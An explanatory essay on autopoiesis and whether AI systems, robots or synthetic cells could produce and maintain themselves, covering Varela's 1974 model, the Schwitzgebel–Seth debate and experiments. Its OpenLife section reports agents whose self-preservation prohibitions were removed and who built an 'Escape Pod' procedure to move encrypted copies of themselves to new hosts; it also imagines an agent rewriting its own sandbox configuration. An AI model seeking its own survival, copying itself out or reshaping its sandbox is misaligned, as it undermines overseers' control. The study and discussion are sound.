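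For the simulated cell, the answer to the first five questions is yes. One can find its edge by watching where catalysts and free links stop. Its parts are the links and the catalyst, and they interact. The ring holds because links bond to their neighbours, and the catalyst makes those links from substrate that enters through the ring. The fourth question does exclude some other simulations. One is a later model by Bourgine and Stewart, mentioned by De Loor and colleagues, whose designers fixed the membrane's position in advance.

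The sixth question is harder because nothing in the simulation makes the catalyst, so the cell passes only through the exception for permanent parts. von Kamp (2002), in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, objects that this exception contradicts the circular production at the core of the definition. He concludes that the cells in the version he started from were not autopoietic, though he thinks those in his extended version are. A separate dispute is whether any simulated cell is autopoietic or only depicts something that would be.

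### The rule that was missing

The computer scientist Barry McMullin tried to rebuild the model in the 1990s. McMullin (1997) reports significant discrepancies between the algorithm in the 1974 paper and the results printed with it. Varela let him publish some old documentation and FORTRAN IV source code. By comparing this code with the printed results, McMullin found an important rule that every description of the model had left out.

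McMullin and Varela (1997) call the rule chain-based bond inhibition. Von Kamp explains that two links cannot bond if either is next to a chain link, which is a link that already has two bonds. Without this rule, the free links inside a cell tend to bond with one another, and bonded links cannot move. The cell may then be full of spare links that cannot travel to a gap when the membrane breaks.

The omission mattered because the model was supposed to demonstrate repair. The published description included a catalyst, a membrane and rules for production, bonding and decay. A reader could have agreed with every step of the argument and answered yes to all six questions, but a program built from that description would have lacked a rule that the cell needs to maintain itself. This was a fault in the evidence, not in the definition, because the six questions do not depend on any particular model.

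The new program did not show that the old algorithm worked either. In a second report from 1997, McMullin explains that he essentially set that algorithm aside because of problems in interpreting it, and kept only the general scheme of reactions. McMullin and Varela did get cells that formed spontaneously and persisted, which shows that this kind of chemistry can sustain a cell when it includes the missing rule.

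They also argued that researchers should publish complete software as well as summaries of their results. The same applies to AI agents. A diagram with an arrow from "agent" to "improved agent" is weak evidence of self-production. Better evidence would be the code and the log of a run in which someone deleted a part and the agent made a new one.

### Three places to draw the boundary

Suppose a company runs a coding agent that writes programs, searches the web and keeps notes in files for later tasks. The question of whether "the AI" is autopoietic could be about the stored weights, the running agent with its memory and files, or the whole company with its staff and data centres. Strictly, one should stop at the first "no", but answering the remaining questions shows how much each candidate lacks.

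| Question | Stored weights | Running agent | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Can one find a boundary? | Yes | Yes, after deciding what to do about shared parts | Yes, roughly |
| 2. Does it consist of parts? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Do the parts act on and change one another? | No | Yes, while it runs | Yes |
| 4. Do the boundary's parts hold it in place? | No | Usually no | Arguable |
| 5. Does it make the boundary's parts? | No | At most some of them | Some of them |
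| 6. Does it make all its other parts? | No | No, unless the exception covers most of them | No |

### The stored weights

A file of weights has a definite size, and its parts are numbers. The third question is the first to raise a problem, because nothing happens among numbers in storage. Varela, Maturana and Uribe make a similar point about their own model. Stopping the simulation while the ring enclosed a catalyst would leave every particle in the right place, but the result would be a crystal, not an autopoietic system. A stored file is not autopoietic for the same reason.

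Whitaker explains the third question as asking whether a thing is as it is because of how its parts relate, and not simply because of the parts' individual properties. A model's weights pass that test, since putting the same numbers in a random order would ruin the model. But the original wording also refers to interactions among the parts and to changes they undergo. When a computer runs the model, the processor reads the weights and uses them in calculations but ordinarily leaves them unchanged.

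Even if one accepts the objection, the remaining answers are no. Engineers chose how many weights the model would have, and a training program set their values. The storage system keeps track of where the file begins and ends. The weights do not wear out as enzymes do, and if a disk fails, other software or a technician restores the file from a backup.

Training a model on its own earlier outputs, as in Tallam's loop, can look like self-production. The 1974 paper discusses a comparable case in biology, the ribosome, which builds a cell's proteins and consists partly of proteins that other ribosomes have built. Varela, Maturana and Uribe nevertheless call it allopoietic, because the processes that produce a whole ribosome are not the ones it carries out. Similarly, a model's text can be an ingredient of its successor even though the model does not carry out the training.

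### The running agent

The running agent is a better candidate because it does things. One can find its boundary by giving it tasks that involve various files and websites and seeing which requests the computer blocks. However, a single copy of the weights often serves many agents at once, so one has to decide whether that copy is part of each agent or of their surroundings.

The agent's parts also act on one another. A note saved on Monday changes what the model writes on Tuesday, and that text may lead the software to revise the note. The parts interact only while the agent is running. Between tasks its files sit in storage, much like the weights. The theory does not specify how long an interruption can last before a system stops counting as autopoietic. Von Kamp raises the same problem about a simulated cell whose membrane has broken but not yet closed again.

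The agent fits the fourth question less well. Engineers often confine an agent to a sandbox, a restricted area of a computer from which it can reach only certain files and networks. The operating system enforces this boundary, not the agent's notes and programs. The agent also doesn't depend on its sandbox as a cell depends on its membrane. Varela, Maturana and Uribe suggested that chemists might make an autopoietic liposome, a tiny bubble of lipids, if the reactions that made its lipids could happen only at the concentrations found inside it. An agent can usually go on writing notes and programs without its sandbox.

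An agent with wide permissions might write the configuration file for its own sandbox, or set up a new sandbox and move into it. It would then have made part of its boundary, though it would still rely on an operating system that other people wrote. A defender could also argue that software needs nothing like a membrane. Von Kamp points out that the formal definition of autopoiesis does not mention a boundary, although the six questions do. But it does require the components to determine how far the network extends. An agent might do this by keeping a list of the files and programs it treats as its own, provided the list affected which of them it maintained.

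Some of the agent's parts count under the sixth question. The agent writes its memory files, and it may write a small program to use in later work, such as one that searches its notes. A log that nothing reads would not count, because every part has to help produce others.

The agent does not ordinarily make its weights, but the exception for permanent parts might cover them. The weights resemble the catalyst in the 1974 model because they stay the same while contributing to almost everything the agent writes. Nothing in the simulated cell makes the catalyst either, so anyone who accepts that the cell is autopoietic has to take this argument seriously.

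The processors are much harder to excuse, because the agent did not make them and they are not permanent. They eventually fail, and technicians replace them with others from a factory. One might reply that processors are only the medium in which the agent exists, since Varela, Maturana and Uribe did not count the computer that ran their simulation as part of the cell. They say a system that passes all six questions is autopoietic "in the space in which its components exist", and the agent's space could be one of files and programs.

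That reply is consistent, but it greatly narrows the claim. An agent that produced all its own software would still depend on others for its hardware, so calling it autopoietic would not show that it could keep itself running in the physical world. A defender also cannot count the processors as parts but treat them as less essential than the weights, because Varela, Maturana and Uribe reject the idea that some components determine what the system is while others merely help. In their view, every component that takes part in the network is necessary to it.

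Even within software, today's agents normally rely on much that they did not write, including the operating system, the programming language and the program that runs the loop. To answer yes to the sixth question, one would have to treat all of these as permanent parts. In the 1974 cell, the exception for permanent parts covered only the catalyst. If it covered most of an agent, the question would exclude very little, which is a good reason to share von Kamp's doubts about it.

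Feeding an agent's output back in as input does not give it organisational closure, which Rubin and colleagues interpret as a circle of efficient causes, meaning the things that do the making. In a typical agent, only text goes round the loop, while processors and software do the making. If an agent could rebuild the program running its loop, and whatever enforces its boundary, after someone had deleted them, it would have a serious claim to produce itself as software, though not as a machine.

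### The company

The company renews far more of its parts. Its staff train new models, rewrite the software, replace broken servers and recruit more staff. Its contracts and property roughly mark its boundary, although contractors and rented data centres make that boundary less clear.

Whether the company maintains its own boundary is debatable. Its managers and lawyers write and sign the employment contracts that make people part of it, and its guards and locks keep others out of its buildings. But courts enforce the contracts, and other firms usually make the locks. Varela's doubts about calling human institutions autopoietic would presumably apply here too.

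The sixth question has a clearer answer. An AI company typically buys its processors, or designs them and pays another firm to manufacture them. It also recruits people it did not produce, since families raised them and schools taught them. The exception for permanent parts does not apply to these employees, because they leave and retire, and the company has to replace them from outside.

If the boundary were widened to include the chip factories, power stations, schools and families, the system would make more of its own parts, but it would also contain many more people. The company comes closer to renewing itself than the agent does only because people do much of the work, so it is no evidence that an AI system could renew itself without them. If the staff left and the buildings and computers remained, some programs would still restart after a crash, but nobody would replace the servers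 as they failed.

### Common mistakes

One can easily move the system's boundary in the middle of an argument. Suppose someone says that an AI system replaces its own hardware and contains no people. The first claim may be true of the company, whose technicians replace servers, and the second of the running agent, but neither system fits both. To avoid this, one can list the system's parts before asking the first question and keep to that list through the sixth. One can then try another boundary, starting again from the first question.

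A related error is to count copying as production. An agent that copies its weights and software to a second server has not renewed any of its own parts, so the copy is not a reason to answer yes to the fifth or sixth question.

Copying can be part of production, as when a cell copies its DNA and the new DNA helps make the cell's other components. But an agent that restores a damaged program from a stored original made elsewhere is only maintaining itself, like the supervising program in the online shop.

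People also mistake changing a setting for making a component. An agent might change a number in a file so that it checks its work three times instead of once. It then behaves differently but has the same parts as before. In the 1974 model, a catalyst makes a new component when it turns two substrate particles into a link, whereas a link that bonds with its neighbour only changes its state.

The difference between making a part and changing a setting is sometimes less clear, because the fifth question allows a system to make parts by transforming older ones, and an agent that rewrites a whole memory file could be said to have done that. One can check by deleting the new version and seeing whether the agent loses the ability to make anything else. If the file contained instructions that the agent needed for writing its other programs, it was a working part. If the agent only goes back to checking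 its work once, the file held a setting.

Retraining changes the values of existing parts if each weight counts as a part, but it replaces the old part with a new one if the whole file of weights does. Either choice is reasonable, but it has to stay the same for all six questions. One also has to ask whether the agent carried out the training or only supplied text for it.

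## Judging whether an artificial system could ever qualify

Today's language-model agents fail the original test, but that does not settle whether a future machine could pass it. Ruling out every artificial system requires a reason that also applies to machines nobody has built, such as that only living matter can have the required organisation, or that no computer could implement it. Likewise, describing a possible autopoietic machine does not show whether any product now on sale is autopoietic.

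### A robot that orders its own spare parts

In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2025), a blog post whose argument he later took up in a journal commentary, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a hypothetical robot that runs on solar power and moves towards light when its charge is low. It walks on two legs and uses a gyroscope, tilt detectors and cameras to stay upright. Its modules are held together by electromagnets, so if it runs out of power it falls apart and can no longer move towards the light it needs to recharge.

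The robot also repairs itself. If the upper part of its left leg breaks, it detects the fault and orders a replacement. It scans the new part on arrival, rejects it if it is incompatible, and otherwise swaps it for the damaged one. It can even replace one of its three processors, running on the other two while it waits for a delivery. A plastic shell separates it from its surroundings. Light sensors inside the shell detect cracks, cameras inspect the outside, and the robot replaces damaged sections. For anyone who thinks the system must also repel intruders, Schwitzgebel supposes that some deliveries contain fake parts that look right but would ruin the robot, and that it has to get better at spotting them as the fakes improve.

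Schwitzgebel calls this robot "minimally autopoietic" and sees no obstacle in principle to building it with standard AI and engineering. He considers the objection that it replaces parts only when they fail, whereas a cell renews itself all the time. He doubts that renewal has to be continuous, and the fact that some proteins in the lens of the human eye last a lifetime supports him. To answer the objection anyway, he imagines the robot in an acidic place that constantly corrodes its shell, with fine tubes that release lacquer where the coating needs it. This robot renews its coating continually, but it doesn't make the lacquer, which comes from a refillable bag.

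Unlike the robot, a human body also maintains itself at several levels, as cells, organs and a whole person. Schwitzgebel replies that nothing obviously requires more than one level. If something did, one could imagine subsystems inside the robot that also maintain themselves, or a group of robots that maintains itself by recruiting and ejecting members. A simpler reply is that a bacterium is a standard example of autopoiesis even though it is a single cell.

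His more important argument relies on Maturana and Varela's statement that organisation fixes only the relations among components, from which he infers that autopoiesis does not need biological material. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which is much more sceptical of claims about machine minds, accepts that the criterion is neutral about materials in principle, but argues that the network must produce its components from raw matter. Under Maturana and Varela's statement, an engineer could use plastic instead of protein, but the network would still have to produce its components, because production is one of the relations that the components must generate.

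Schwitzgebel suggests that his desktop computer may already be autopoietic. It checks itself for errors, updates its software, repels viruses, and sometimes prompts him to get new hardware. But an allopoietic machine such as a car does much the same when its warning light prompts the owner to buy tyres.

### Why Seth thinks computers fall short

Schwitzgebel was replying to the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness may depend on life. Autopoiesis is a large part of Seth's argument. He writes that for systems that regenerate their own material, "there really is no way to separate what they are from what they do."

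An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and so helps supply the materials and energy the cell uses to make more enzymes. A processor's calculations, by contrast, do not make or repair silicon. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that a program gives the same result on another computer and can move there if the first one fails. Seth doubts that brains allow this separation. He cites a study suggesting that some of a neuron's electrical spikes protect it from a build-up of damaging chemicals. If so, those spikes help maintain the cell as well as carry signals.

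A system's function can be inseparable from its physical makeup, however, without the system producing itself, as one of Seth's own examples shows. The researcher Adrian Thompson used evolutionary algorithms to configure computer chips for various functions. Some of the resulting designs relied on where components lay in relation to the chip's power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures. What the chips did depended closely on their physical makeup, but they were made in a factory, not by their own operation.

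Inseparability does not restrict autopoiesis to carbon either. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post points out that if a cell's function is to make and maintain cells, a silicon system that maintained silicon systems would have a different function, rather than the same function in a different material. Each could still produce itself. Seth also explicitly allows for life that is not based on carbon. He concludes that, if his positive arguments are right, truly conscious machines would have to be "in some relevant sense alive".

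In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, the consciousness researcher Johannes Kleiner objects that many of the properties Seth discusses are unique to living things only for now. Some AI systems already use predictive processing, in which a system constantly compares its predictions with what it senses, and engineers may find self-maintenance useful too. Someone who defines life by such properties may soon have to call certain machines alive, or else keep switching to properties that machines still lack. This is a good reason not to conclude that machines will never have a property because they lack it now. But none of Kleiner's examples of existing technology is a machine that makes its own components, so they do not show that machines will soon be able to do this.

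### Bought legs and vitamins

Seth answered Schwitzgebel in his published response to the commentators, and *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness* (2026), a later post on Schwitzgebel's blog, The Splintered Mind, reports the exchange. Seth objects that the robot depends on its environment for ready-made components. He grants that a robot that made its own components from "generic substrates" with limited energy might truly be autopoietic, but says it would be much closer to a living system than any existing computer or robot.

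Schwitzgebel responds that people also depend on supplies. Human bodies cannot make certain vitamins and amino acids, which people sometimes order online. The robot could also do a little manufacturing, such as joining three delivered pieces into a leg. He therefore sees the difference between the robot and humans as one of degree.

Vitamin C is his strongest example, because the body uses it more or less as it arrives. It shows that a self-producing system can get some of its working parts ready-made. But a body that takes in vitamin C still makes its own enzymes, membranes and cells. The robot in the first version of the example makes none of its legs, processors or shell sections, so it would not count as self-producing even if self-production is a matter of degree.

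Amino acids are a weaker comparison. A person who switches from chicken to lentils keeps building human proteins, because digestion breaks both foods down into much the same amino acids and the body's cells link them in a new order. The robot, however, receives legs in a form determined by the supplier and has to reject one made for a different model. Schwitzgebel included the compatibility scan as a sign of self-maintenance, but the robot needs the scan only because it cannot reshape the parts it receives.

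The three-piece leg is harder to dismiss. Joining pieces can be production, since the catalyst in the 1974 model makes a link by combining two particles of substrate. The leg can do something that its separate pieces could not, just as a link can form part of a membrane and substrate cannot. But the robot does not make whatever joins the pieces, presumably an arm controlled by a processor. Both are supplied complete. If its arms could assemble new arms, processors and shell sections from simpler pieces, the parts it made would help make further parts. The robot would then be self-producing at the level of assembly, though it would still take in motors and chips as a cell takes in amino acids.

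Whether that would satisfy Seth depends on how generic the pieces are. A motor is already a complicated machine, designed and built in a factory for a narrow range of uses. The builders of RepRap, a 3D printer that can print many of its own plastic parts, call the motors, electronics and metal rods it cannot print "vitamins". The name is misleading when the "vitamins" include every part that does the making, because it suggests a few small items in a machine that makes nearly everything else.

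Schwitzgebel proposes a spectrum from systems that maintain themselves only minimally to systems that build themselves at many levels, down to their chemical components. He suggests "semi-biological" for the middle, and agrees with Seth that a machine at the far end might deserve to be called biological. Maturana and Varela would have rejected the spectrum because they allowed no intermediate cases. For judging machines, the spectrum is more informative than a yes or no, provided that it measures which of its own parts a system makes rather than how well it maintains them.

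### Whether a computed membrane is a boundary

Schwitzgebel's robot would at least be a physical object, whereas the simulated cell of 1974 is a pattern in a running program. Theorists disagree about whether the cell's membrane is a boundary or only a description of one.

Seth points out that simulating something does not usually bring it about, since nothing gets wet inside a computer that simulates rain. But a computer can play chess, or at least a version of it. A simulation is guaranteed to be the real thing only when computation is enough to produce it. The dispute is therefore about whether self-production requires certain physical materials, as rain requires water, or only steps that follow rules, as chess does.

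Randall Beer's studies of the Game of Life are the clearest case for the comparison with chess. The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead squares that all update together in steps. A live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square becomes live if exactly three are. All other squares are dead at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five live squares that changes shape at each step and returns to its original shape after four steps, one square further along a diagonal.

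In *Characterizing Autopoiesis in the Game of Life* (2015), Beer treats the live and dead squares as components and each local application of the rule as a process that produces a component. At each step, the glider's squares provide the conditions for the processes that produce its next squares. The dead squares around the live ones form its boundary, because an extra live square there could change what happens next. He concludes that one can describe such patterns as networks of processes that construct themselves and maintain their own boundaries. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), he had worked out which disturbances a glider survives and which destroy it.

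The glider did not make the grid or the rule, but these play the same part in its world as space and the laws of chemistry do in a bacterium's, and the bacterium did not make those either. A stronger objection is that nothing in the Game of Life corresponds to raw material. To "produce" a live square is only to switch its state from dead to live, so there is no difference between making a component and changing a setting. The glider shows that circular production with a boundary can exist among states, but not that such a pattern could make anything out of matter.

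*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* defends the opposite view. It argues that an AI system has no boundary of its own, because it is continuous with its hardware and the power grid, and people choose where to draw the line around it. This is true of the simulated cell as a physical object. The numbers that represent its membrane need not lie in a ring on the memory chip. If the simulated ring broke and never closed again, the computer would keep running as before.

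Mario Villalobos and Pablo Razeto-Barry argue that a living being is an autopoietic *body*, not merely an autopoietic system. If they are right, a simulated cell cannot be a living being, however faithfully it reproduces the relations among a cell's parts. Peeters (2019), in *Steering away from multiple realization*, replies that their view gives up the idea that a living being's location in space could be realised in more than one way, and that they need better reasons for giving it up.

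A simulated membrane really does affect which simulated particles meet, and so what the program calculates next. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* makes a similar point about simulated regulation of the body, which differs physically from biological regulation but may still perform a similar function. One can reasonably call the simulated cell autopoietic in a space of particles on a grid, but, as with an agent made of files and programs, the claim does not extend to the physical world.

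### The argument that self-production cannot be computed

An argument derived from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen would rule out even the modest version of the claim. *Could All Life Be Sentient* (2025) describes Rosen's theory of metabolism-repair systems, or (M,R) systems, as one of the main accounts of the minimal organisation of life, alongside autopoiesis. Rosen calls a system "closed to efficient causation" if it produces all of its parts that produce anything.

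In symbols, the system consists of three functions:

f(a) = b

Φ(b) = f

β(f) = Φ

Here f is metabolism, which turns raw materials a into products b. Metabolism wears out, so a repair process Φ uses the products to make f again. Repair wears out too, so a further process β uses f to restore Φ. Something would then have to restore β, and so on without end. Rosen avoided this by letting b serve as β. If two different repair processes never make the same f from b, then b and f together determine Φ, so b determines the step from f back to Φ. Metabolism already produces b, so no further process is needed to restore β.

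Rosen argued that no computer program could fully capture such a circle. A program starts from instructions that somebody has supplied, and in his view a machine always has some maker outside the loop. In a living system, f depends on Φ, Φ on β, β on b, and b on f, so no function comes first. He concluded that a living system must have at least one model that a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, cannot simulate.

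*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) restates the case and extends it to autopoiesis. It credits Letelier, Marín and Mpodozis with showing that autopoietic systems are a restricted, material kind of (M,R) system. If that is right, any limit that holds for all (M,R) systems also holds for autopoietic ones. The paper also argues that computation exists only relative to an observer, since a voltage counts as a 1 only because someone has decided it does. But one circuit can switch another on without anyone interpreting the voltage. The argument may show that symbols depend on interpretation without showing that physical processes in a machine cannot sustain one another.

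Critics have attacked the proof itself. Chu and Ho (2006), in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life*, concluded that some of Rosen's central notions were ill defined and that the proof was wrong. Rosen's former student A. H. Louie replied that they had misunderstood his definition of a mechanism. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A Computable Expression of Closure to Efficient Causation*, expressed Rosen's circle in the lambda calculus, a mathematical language in which a function can take other functions, or even itself, as input. A circular definition can therefore have a solution. Mossio and his colleagues acknowledged that other properties of living things might still not be computable.

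A year later, Piedrafita and colleagues, in *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System*, modelled three interlocking cycles of reactions in which the system makes every catalyst it uses. The modelled system reached a steady state and kept it even though the catalysts continually broke down. This is evidence that computers can tell us something useful about systems of this kind, though a defender of Rosen can answer that calculating the concentrations is not the same as capturing the closure.

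The dispute over Rosen's argument has limited bearing on whether an artificial system could produce itself. His argument concerns what a program can capture, so even if it is valid, it does not rule out a robot that uses motors and metal to make its own arms. If his critics are right, a computer can model a self-producing system, but this does not show that the computer produces itself.

### Building self-producing systems from chemicals

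Chemists have made more progress than roboticists, because molecules can assemble themselves. The chemist Pier Luigi Luisi worked with Varela on the idea of a minimal autopoietic system and then looked for one in the laboratory. *Autocatalytic Self-Replicating Micelles as Models for Prebiotic Structures* (Bachmann, Luisi and Lang, 1992) reports an experiment that began with an oily compound, ethyl caprylate, on alkaline water. The oil slowly breaks down into caprylate, a soap-like molecule. When there is enough caprylate, its molecules gather into tiny spheres called micelles, which take up more of the oil and greatly speed up its breakdown. This makes more caprylate and so more micelles.

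Luisi's reaction takes place in a flask, like the autocatalysis that Maturana and Varela excluded, but its products form small structures with their own surfaces, and these structures speed up the reaction.

However, the micelles only multiplied, and nothing in the experiment broke them down. In *A Chemical Model of Homeostasis*, Zepik, Blöchliger and Luisi (2001) used vesicles, hollow bubbles with a membrane, made of the fatty acid oleate. One reaction supplied new oleate and another destroyed it. The vesicles increased in number when production was faster and disappeared when destruction was faster. When the two rates matched, the population held steady while its molecules changed.

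These vesicles are about as simple as self-producing systems can get. They have no enzymes or genes, and the experimenters supply a precursor that is one chemical step away from the finished membrane molecule. Completing that step is no more manufacturing than joining three pieces into a leg, but the finished molecules help to make more membrane molecules, while a new leg does not help to make more legs.

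One of two approaches biologists have taken to building whole cells is to start with a living cell and simplify it. Hutchison and colleagues (2016), in *Design and Synthesis of a Minimal Bacterial Genome*, made a genome of only 473 genes and put it into an existing bacterium, which then grew and divided under the new genome's control. The resulting cell has to take in many ready-made molecules, including amino acids, but it makes its own proteins from them. It is still clearly autopoietic despite this dependence, which makes it a useful comparison for the vitamin argument.

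Others start from separate molecules. In *A Partially Self-Regenerating Synthetic Cell*, Lavickova, Laohakunakorn and Maerkl (2020) put purified protein-making machinery into tiny reactors. The machinery remade some of its own proteins from DNA and kept working for more than a day. The researchers supplied the reactors' walls and the ribosomes that build the proteins.

Two experiments from 2025 focused on membranes. In *Abiotic Lipid Metabolism Enables Membrane Plasticity in Artificial Cells*, Fracassi and colleagues used chemical fuel to drive a cycle that formed lipids and maintained the membranes made from them. At Harvard, Katla, Lin and Pérez-Mercader mixed simple carbon-based molecules with water under green light. The mixture produced molecules that assembled into vesicles, which released material that formed a new generation of vesicles.

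| System | What it makes for itself | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Luisi's micelles and vesicles | Molecules of the micelle or membrane | A precursor one step from the finished molecule |
| Cell with a minimal genome | Its proteins, its membrane and copies of its DNA | The original genome, a host cell and a rich mixture of nutrients |
| Partially self-regenerating system | Some of the proteins in its protein-making machinery | DNA, ribosomes, the other proteins, fuel and the reactor's walls |
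| Artificial membranes (Fracassi and colleagues) | Membrane lipids | Lipid precursors and chemical fuel |
| Light-driven vesicles (Katla and colleagues) | The molecules that form the vesicles | The starting molecules and light |

Seth thinks synthetic biology comes closest to an autopoietic system of human design, but falls short because people have so far modified cells, not created them from scratch. That is a fair point about how much people have designed, but the modified cells are still autopoietic. A bacterium with a genome that people wrote is partly artificial but still fully self-producing, and Maturana and Varela's definition concerns what a system keeps producing, not how it began.

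The nearest thing to an autopoietic AI system is the equipment Seth mentions, in which living nerve cells connect to an ordinary computer. Each nerve cell makes its own proteins and membrane, while the electrodes and processors come from factories. The device therefore has autopoietic parts but is not itself autopoietic, which would require it to grow its own electronics.

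## Counting what a system still gets from people

No AI system today makes its own processors, but a company that calls its product autopoietic may only mean that the product maintains itself. Self-maintenance means acting so as to keep running, whoever made the parts, and it comes in degrees. A family that grows its own food and mends its own roof does far more of it than a program that restarts itself after a crash. To judge how much a system maintains itself, one can list what it needs, then ask who supplies each item and what would happen if they stopped.

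### Turning the claim into a list

Suppose a small firm says that the agent answering its customers' emails has maintained itself for a year. The agent needs at least seven things, and people normally supply all of them.

| Input | Who usually supplies it | What happens if they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | A power company | The agent stops at once, or when the backup batteries run out |
| Hardware | Chip factories and a data centre's technicians | The agent runs until too many machines have failed |
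| Money | The firm | The data centre cuts the agent off when a bill goes unpaid |
| Accounts and legal standing | The firm, which signs the contracts and owns the accounts | The agent loses its email address and its access to other services |
| Repairs | Engineers | The agent runs until it meets a fault or a change that it cannot handle |
| Training | The company that trained the model | The agent keeps working, but its knowledge goes out of date |
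| Goals | The firm's managers | The agent keeps following its last instructions, whether or not they still make sense |

An agent can go without some of these inputs for much longer than others. A power cut can stop it within seconds, whereas a model that nobody retrains may stay useful for a year or more. If no engineer touched the agent for a year, that is good evidence that it needs few repairs. It is weak evidence about hardware that normally lasts five years, and no evidence about electricity, because the power company never stopped supplying it.

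People sometimes supply things to the agent through a machine. For example, a script might pay the electricity bill every month with money that a manager put in the account. One therefore has to trace each input back to either a person or something the agent did itself.

Some inputs don't come from people. A bacterium in a pond needs sugar, but nobody has to supply it. With a solar panel, the agent wouldn't need the power company until the panel had to be replaced. Schwitzgebel's imagined robot runs on sunlight but orders its legs from a supplier, so it needs people for hardware but not for energy.

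Paying for something is also different from making it. If the agent earned enough to cover its bills, the firm could stop giving it money, and the agent would support itself in the same sense as a person who buys food with their wages. But it would still need somebody to generate the electricity, replace the servers and accept its payments.

### Six agents on a budget

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could earn enough money to cover their own running costs. The researchers ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June, and assigned them no tasks. Every call to a language model drew money from a budget, and the researchers treated an empty budget as death.

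Software started each agent at regular intervals. Because a language model retains nothing between sessions, the software then loaded text files in which the agent had recorded its character and rules for acting. The agent could rewrite these files, search its stored memories, run programs, post online and exchange messages with people and the other agents.

The agents started with 600 US dollars, and the money ran out before any of them earned enough to keep going. From 9 May the researchers kept them running with an allowance of 15 dollars a day. The first income came near the end of the period, when a stranger paid 5 dollars for a short book that an agent called sami had compiled from its own essays and put on sale about six days earlier.

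Masumori and colleagues do not state whether the 600 dollars and the daily 15 dollars were for each agent or for all six together, so how much of the allowance the sale replaced can be calculated in two ways. At 15 dollars a day, the allowance for the 38 days from 9 May to 15 June comes to 570 dollars.

| If the 15 dollars a day was for | Total allowance, 9 May to 15 June | The sale as a share of it | How long 5 dollars would fund sami |
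|---|---|---|---|
| All six agents, in equal parts | 570 dollars | 0.9 per cent | Two days |
| Each agent | 3,420 dollars | 0.15 per cent | Eight hours |

On either reading, the agents earned less than 1 per cent of what people gave them in those weeks, even without counting the original 600 dollars. One sale is also too few to show that an agent has a steady income.

The researchers gave the agents much more than money. Early in the run, the timer woke sami every five minutes, including dozens of times a night, and most of its daily budget went on waking up and going back to sleep. If the researchers had not lengthened the interval, sami would probably have run out of money much sooner. They later let the agents set the interval themselves, which was a real gain in self-maintenance because it moved one small task from people to the agents.

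The researchers also created accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents requested. A seventh agent, kei, applied some of these changes to the code under human oversight. Masumori and colleagues explain much of this help was necessary because the internet is built for human users. Websites require phone numbers and use puzzles to keep software out, and an agent cannot obtain a legal identity or a wallet without a person.

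Some of the agents' dependence therefore came from other people's rules, not from a lack of skill. If websites began to admit agents, the entry for accounts might become much shorter. But Masumori and colleagues also found an internal cause, which access to websites would not fix. A language model may be good at solving a problem that someone gives it but much worse at finding the problems it must solve to keep running.

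The models came from outside too. Five of the six agents used models supplied by Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. If a supplier had withdrawn access, the agents using its models would have stopped until someone connected them to another model. The sixth agent, nyx, ran on a local copy of a model, so it could have kept running if the model's maker had withdrawn the model, but not if its own computer had failed.

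The agents prepared for such a failure by building a procedure called Escape Pod. The group must agree that an agent's host computer has failed before an encrypted copy of the agent may move elsewhere. This could reduce an agent's dependence on one machine, but someone would still have to provide the next one.

### Who supplied the wish to survive

It is harder to tell where the OpenLife agents' goals come from. Over the twelve weeks, a growing share of the agents' messages were spontaneous, which Masumori and colleagues define as sent when nobody had written to the agent in the previous 15 minutes. One might take this as a sign that the agents had begun to act for themselves.

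The platform the researchers had built on came with instructions that each agent was a personal assistant with no goals of its own and should not try to preserve itself or gather resources. In late April, the researchers deleted these instructions and described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". They also replaced the labels "Assistant" and "User" with "Self" and "Other" in the transcripts that the agents read.

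Spontaneous activity then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues accept that the new instructions probably caused much of the rise, and that they cannot separate this effect from anything that emerged by itself. They also made other changes during the run, and the agents could come across descriptions of the project online. A message counted as "spontaneous" if it answered no other message, but a timer woke the agents, so such a message might still have been a response to the timer.

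A cleaner experiment would run two groups of agents at the same time, with the same tools and budgets, and change the instructions for only one. Without that comparison, the safest entry under "goals" is that people supplied at least part of the agents' aim of staying alive. The agents became more active but no more self-supporting, since they still earned almost nothing.

Masumori and colleagues claim "neither closure nor autopoiesis". An agent in their system rewrites the files that shape its next session, and they describe this as a limited loop of self-reconstruction, which is accurate for that layer of the software. They also defend the human help as part of their method, which was to build a system that tries to persist, wait to see what it lacked, and then add it.

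That is a sensible way to find out what agents need, but it means the agents did not maintain themselves for the full twelve weeks they ran. A log of the date and cause of every repair would show the longest each agent ran without help.

### A week without repairs

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes a test that fixes such a period in advance. A system has "maintenance closure" if it keeps a set share of its original performance (80 per cent by default) for a set number of days (seven by default) with no human patches. During that time, the testers deliberately change things it relies on, such as website layouts and software library versions.

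Chojecki measures performance with an index that combines ten scores between 0 and 1, for abilities such as planning, memory and the use of tools. If all ten have the same weight, the index is their geometric mean:

C = (x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀)^(1/10)

A low score pulls a geometric mean down more than it would an ordinary average. Suppose there were only two scores, 0.9 for planning and 0.4 for using tools. The index would be √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6, and the system would have to keep it at or above 0.48. If the altered websites reduced the score for using tools to 0.25, the index would fall to √(0.9 × 0.25), or about 0.474, and the system would fail.

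An ordinary average would have fallen only from 0.65 to 0.575, or 88 per cent of its starting value, so the system would have passed. The geometric mean is the better measure here, because an agent that can still plan but can hardly use its tools will not keep itself running for long.

Unlike most claims of self-maintenance, this one can clearly fail, but it covers only repairs. Chojecki records processor time, payments for outside services and the minutes operators spend as costs, but the test does not require the system to meet those costs itself, so an agent could pass while a company paid all its bills. Seven days is also too short to learn much about worn-out hardware or an outdated model.

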